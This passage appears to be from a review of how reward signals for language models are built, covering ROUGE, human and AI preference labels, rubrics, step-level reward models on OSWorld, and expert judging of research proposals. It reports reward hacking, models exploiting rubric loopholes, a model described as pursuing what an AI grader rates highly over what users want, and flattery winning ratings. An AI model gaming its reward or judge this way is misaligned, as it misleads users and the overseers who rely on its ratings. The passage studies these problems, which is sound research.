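ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained on human feedback. On this second group, the reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

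One problem with ROUGE is that the reference summaries can be poor. On a collection of news articles, labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the official summary. In 20 cases the researchers examined where that preference was strong, the official summary left out a key point in 13 and contained information that wasn't in the article in 10. A score based on overlap with the reference rewards a model for repeating such faults.

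The comparison is good evidence against using ROUGE as a reward, but ROUGE is a weak baseline. Its designers meant it as a low-effort way to evaluate summaries, and nobody had spent months tuning it as a reward, the way researchers have tuned rewards for simulated robots.

Reinforcement learning against the reward model produced large gains. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Labellers liked longer summaries, and length explains about a third of the gap between human feedback and imitation for the 6.7-billion-parameter models. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the larger human-feedback model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time.

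Labelling summaries took much more work than labelling Atari clips. An earlier project had produced summaries that its labellers liked but its researchers did not, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their judgements. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The comparisons took thousands of hours. Even at 2,000 hours, each comparison would have taken almost two minutes, against three to five seconds for a pair of Atari clips. The team could not afford to collect good demonstrations for the same number of hours, so the experiment does not show that comparisons were the best use of that time.

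OpenAI then applied the method to a wide range of instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. They preferred the full-size InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a few examples to follow. The paper did not compare InstructGPT with a model trained on a hand-designed reward, presumably because no such reward existed for following instructions in general.

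### Judgements by a model

Each comparison takes a person minutes, so human judging soon becomes the bottleneck. In 2022 Anthropic's Constitutional AI moved part of the judging to a language model guided by a list of written principles, the constitution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, divides the training into two stages. In the first, the model criticises its own answers against the principles, rewrites them, and learns to imitate the rewrites. In the second, an AI evaluator reads pairs of answers and picks, for example, the less harmful one. Its choices train a reward model, as people's choices would.

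Anthropic had not directly compared human and AI labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) did, using Google's PaLM 2 models.

1. The largest model received instructions, the text and both responses, and wrote out its thoughts on their quality.
2. A program read off the probabilities that the model gave to the answers "1" and "2".
3. The program repeated the question with the responses in reverse order and averaged the results, because models tend to favour a position.

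If the first response scores 0.8 with the responses in one order and 0.6 with them in the other, its label is the average, 0.7. One reward model was trained on labels like these and another on people's original choices. A small language model was then trained against each reward model, and people judged the results.

| Measure | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
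| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful replies. Neither result differs significantly from a tie. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds did not improve on human labels alone.

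The lead in harmlessness is less impressive than it looks, because an assistant that refused every request would always be rated harmless. The AI labels also depended on human judgement, since the researchers chose the best prompt for each task by checking the AI's answers against several thousand human preferences.

They also tried dropping the reward model. A language model rated each new response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, although the model giving the ratings was much smaller than the one that had produced the labels in the table. Rating responses directly avoids relying on comparisons of old responses, which go out of date as the policy changes. But it provides no fresh human labels to correct the ratings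 when the policy finds a new way to exploit them, which is how reward hacking was fixed in Atari.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) sums up a common view that human feedback is "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback is the reverse. Random errors are easier to remove than bias. If each person picks the better of two answers 75% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of nine people will be right about 95% of the time. If a model always favours the longer answer, asking it nine times just repeats the same mistake. However, the description understates human bias, since people also favoured longer summaries and gave a thumbs-up to flattery.

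### Rubrics

Developers can make an AI judge more predictable by giving it a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a set number of points. A rubric for a letter of complaint might give four points for explaining the problem, three for asking for a specific remedy and three for staying polite. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to subjects where no program can check the answer.

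A rubric is in many ways an engineered reward. Somebody has to choose the criteria and decide how many points each is worth, as OpenAI's researchers did with the height and rotation of the backflip. But a language model does the scoring, so the criteria can include qualities that a sensor can't measure, such as "stays polite". That removes one of the main obstacles to hand-written rewards, but people still have to set the weights, and the model being trained can still exploit loopholes in the rubric.

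A model can also learn to please the judge. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression after the model's release in November 2026, and it doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model. But the behavior is what one would expect if AI judges supplied much of the reward.

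### A learned reward against evaluation scripts

Language models increasingly work as agents that operate a computer, where an episode lasts dozens of steps instead of a single reply. The reward for these tasks usually comes from a hand-written script that checks the final result, such as whether a spreadsheet contains the right figures. The reward is sparse, and each new task needs a new script.

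Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, added a reward model that judges every step. On OSWorld, a set of tasks on an ordinary computer desktop, the reward model is itself a language model that can read images. It sees a summary of earlier actions and the screen before and after the latest one, reasons about them, and outputs 1 for progress or −1 for a mistake. It does this three times for each step. The agent's reward for the step is

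step reward = script's verdict on the whole attempt (1 or −1) + average of the three judgements

| Script's verdict | Judgements of the step | Step reward |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Success | 1, −1, −1 | 0.67 |
| Failure | 1, 1, −1 | −0.67 |
| Failure | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

The reward model learns at the same time as the agent. For each judgement, it receives the step reward multiplied by that judgement, so in the second row it receives 0.67 for the 1 and −0.67 for each −1. The system also rewrites tasks that have become too easy or too hard. With all of these methods combined, the agent's success rate rose from 40.4% to 52.1% on the kinds of task it had practised and from 16.1% to 21.3% on other kinds.

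Wang and colleagues also trained the agent on the reward model's judgements alone, and it learned better than an agent trained only on the scripts' verdicts. They present this as a win over "human-labeled" outcomes, but the humans only wrote the scripts and did not judge the agent's behaviour themselves.

The reward model had also learned from the scripts. The average of three judgements is always between −1 and 1, so the step reward never has the opposite sign to the script's verdict. Training therefore pushed the reward model to give positive judgements to steps in attempts that the script had passed and negative judgements to steps in attempts that it had failed. In effect, the reward model spread the script's verdict on a whole attempt over its steps.

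Even so, its predictions remained poor after training. Judging from single steps, it correctly predicted whether an attempt would succeed only 60.4% of the time. Its advantage was probably that it scored every step. The agent made eight attempts at each task, and when all eight failed, the script gave them equal scores and the agent learned nothing. Step-by-step judgements could still separate the better attempts from the worse.

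The experiment therefore supports the older claim that a learned reward can beat a sparse coded one by giving credit for progress. It is not evidence that human feedback can work without the code. The last test left out the scripts, but it doesn't show how long the reward model would stay reliable without them.

### What recent training recipes use

The largest laboratories publish little about how they combine these signals. DeepSeek described how it combined them for R1, and it added preference rewards only near the end of training. The table compares R1 with three other systems whose rewards are documented.

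| System | Reward for qualities that no program can check | Reward for results that a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Human comparisons | None |
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | Human comparisons for helpfulness, AI comparisons for harmlessness | None |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | AI comparisons for helpfulness, labels based on written guidelines for safety | Known answers and software tests |
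| RLAnything, 2026 | AI judgements of single steps | Evaluation scripts and software tests |

In 2020 the whole reward came from human comparisons, which appear in neither of the last two rows. Four systems are too few to describe an industry, and OpenAI still used people's reactions directly in 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o. But the documented training methods suggest that people are contributing more by writing principles, guidelines, answers and tests, and less by judging individual responses. This work is closer to designing a reward than to the live training that this line of research began with.

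### Work that raters cannot judge

Stiennon and colleagues' labellers could read a post and check whether a summary was accurate. Many tasks people now give language models are harder to assess. Even in summarisation, the labellers disagreed about some pairs of summaries. In one pair, the first summary was inaccurate and the second was accurate but missed the point of the post. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second.

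Research proposals are much harder to judge, since nobody knows whether an idea is good until someone has tried it. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by a Claude model. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time, which is about chance, so a reward model trained on such labels would learn very little.

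Baig and colleagues then tested a way to help the raters. After scoring the proposals alone, researchers met in pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They also stated how confident they were. The table shows how often two researchers from outside the discussion agreed with the resulting preferences.

| Preferences included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
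| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Discussion alone did not help. It seems to have helped when the researchers also discarded every judgement its author was unsure of, though the second row is based on only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Some disagreements were real disputes about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

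The improvement was expensive. Four researchers each spent two and a half hours on every group of five questions, or about 90 hours in total for all 45. Only about a fifth of the preferences passed the confidence filter. After keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limiting how often any proposal could appear, Baig and colleagues had 92 pairs left, about one per hour of expert time. At the specialist's wage of $100 an hour assumed earlier, that is almost $100 a label. Agreement on these pairs was 77%, but agreement doesn't prove the experts were right, because they can share a mistake.

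AI models did not reliably agree with the experts. Baig and colleagues asked current models to pick the better proposal in each of the 92 pairs. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, and nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they had been told to ignore this. Removing the question raised accuracy on the 18 affected pairs by 17 points.

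A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and the models wrote little and could not search the web. Some results support this objection. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. But no other model improved consistently with more reasoning. Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks. With 92 pairs, a score can differ from a model's true accuracy by about ten points, so small differences between models mean little.

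The results look very different when an experiment can settle which idea was better. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Sherburn measured how much compute a model needed to match the best human expert's score on each problem. The expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

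The two tests differ in scoring, but also in what the model sees. In TasteVal, it sees the results of its experiments and can change course, while in TASTE it has to judge a plan without seeing results. Silver and Sutton draw the same distinction between grounded rewards and prejudgement. The difference also suggests that a model that often disagrees with experts may still be good at research. Some of the experts' preferences in TASTE may have been wrong, and no one has yet checked them by experiment.

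Anthropic has used automated researchers to look for ways to correct faults in other models. It chose faults that a benchmark can measure, so that the benchmark could be used to test whether a correction had worked. It warns that on tasks that are hard to supervise, flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors pass unnoticed.
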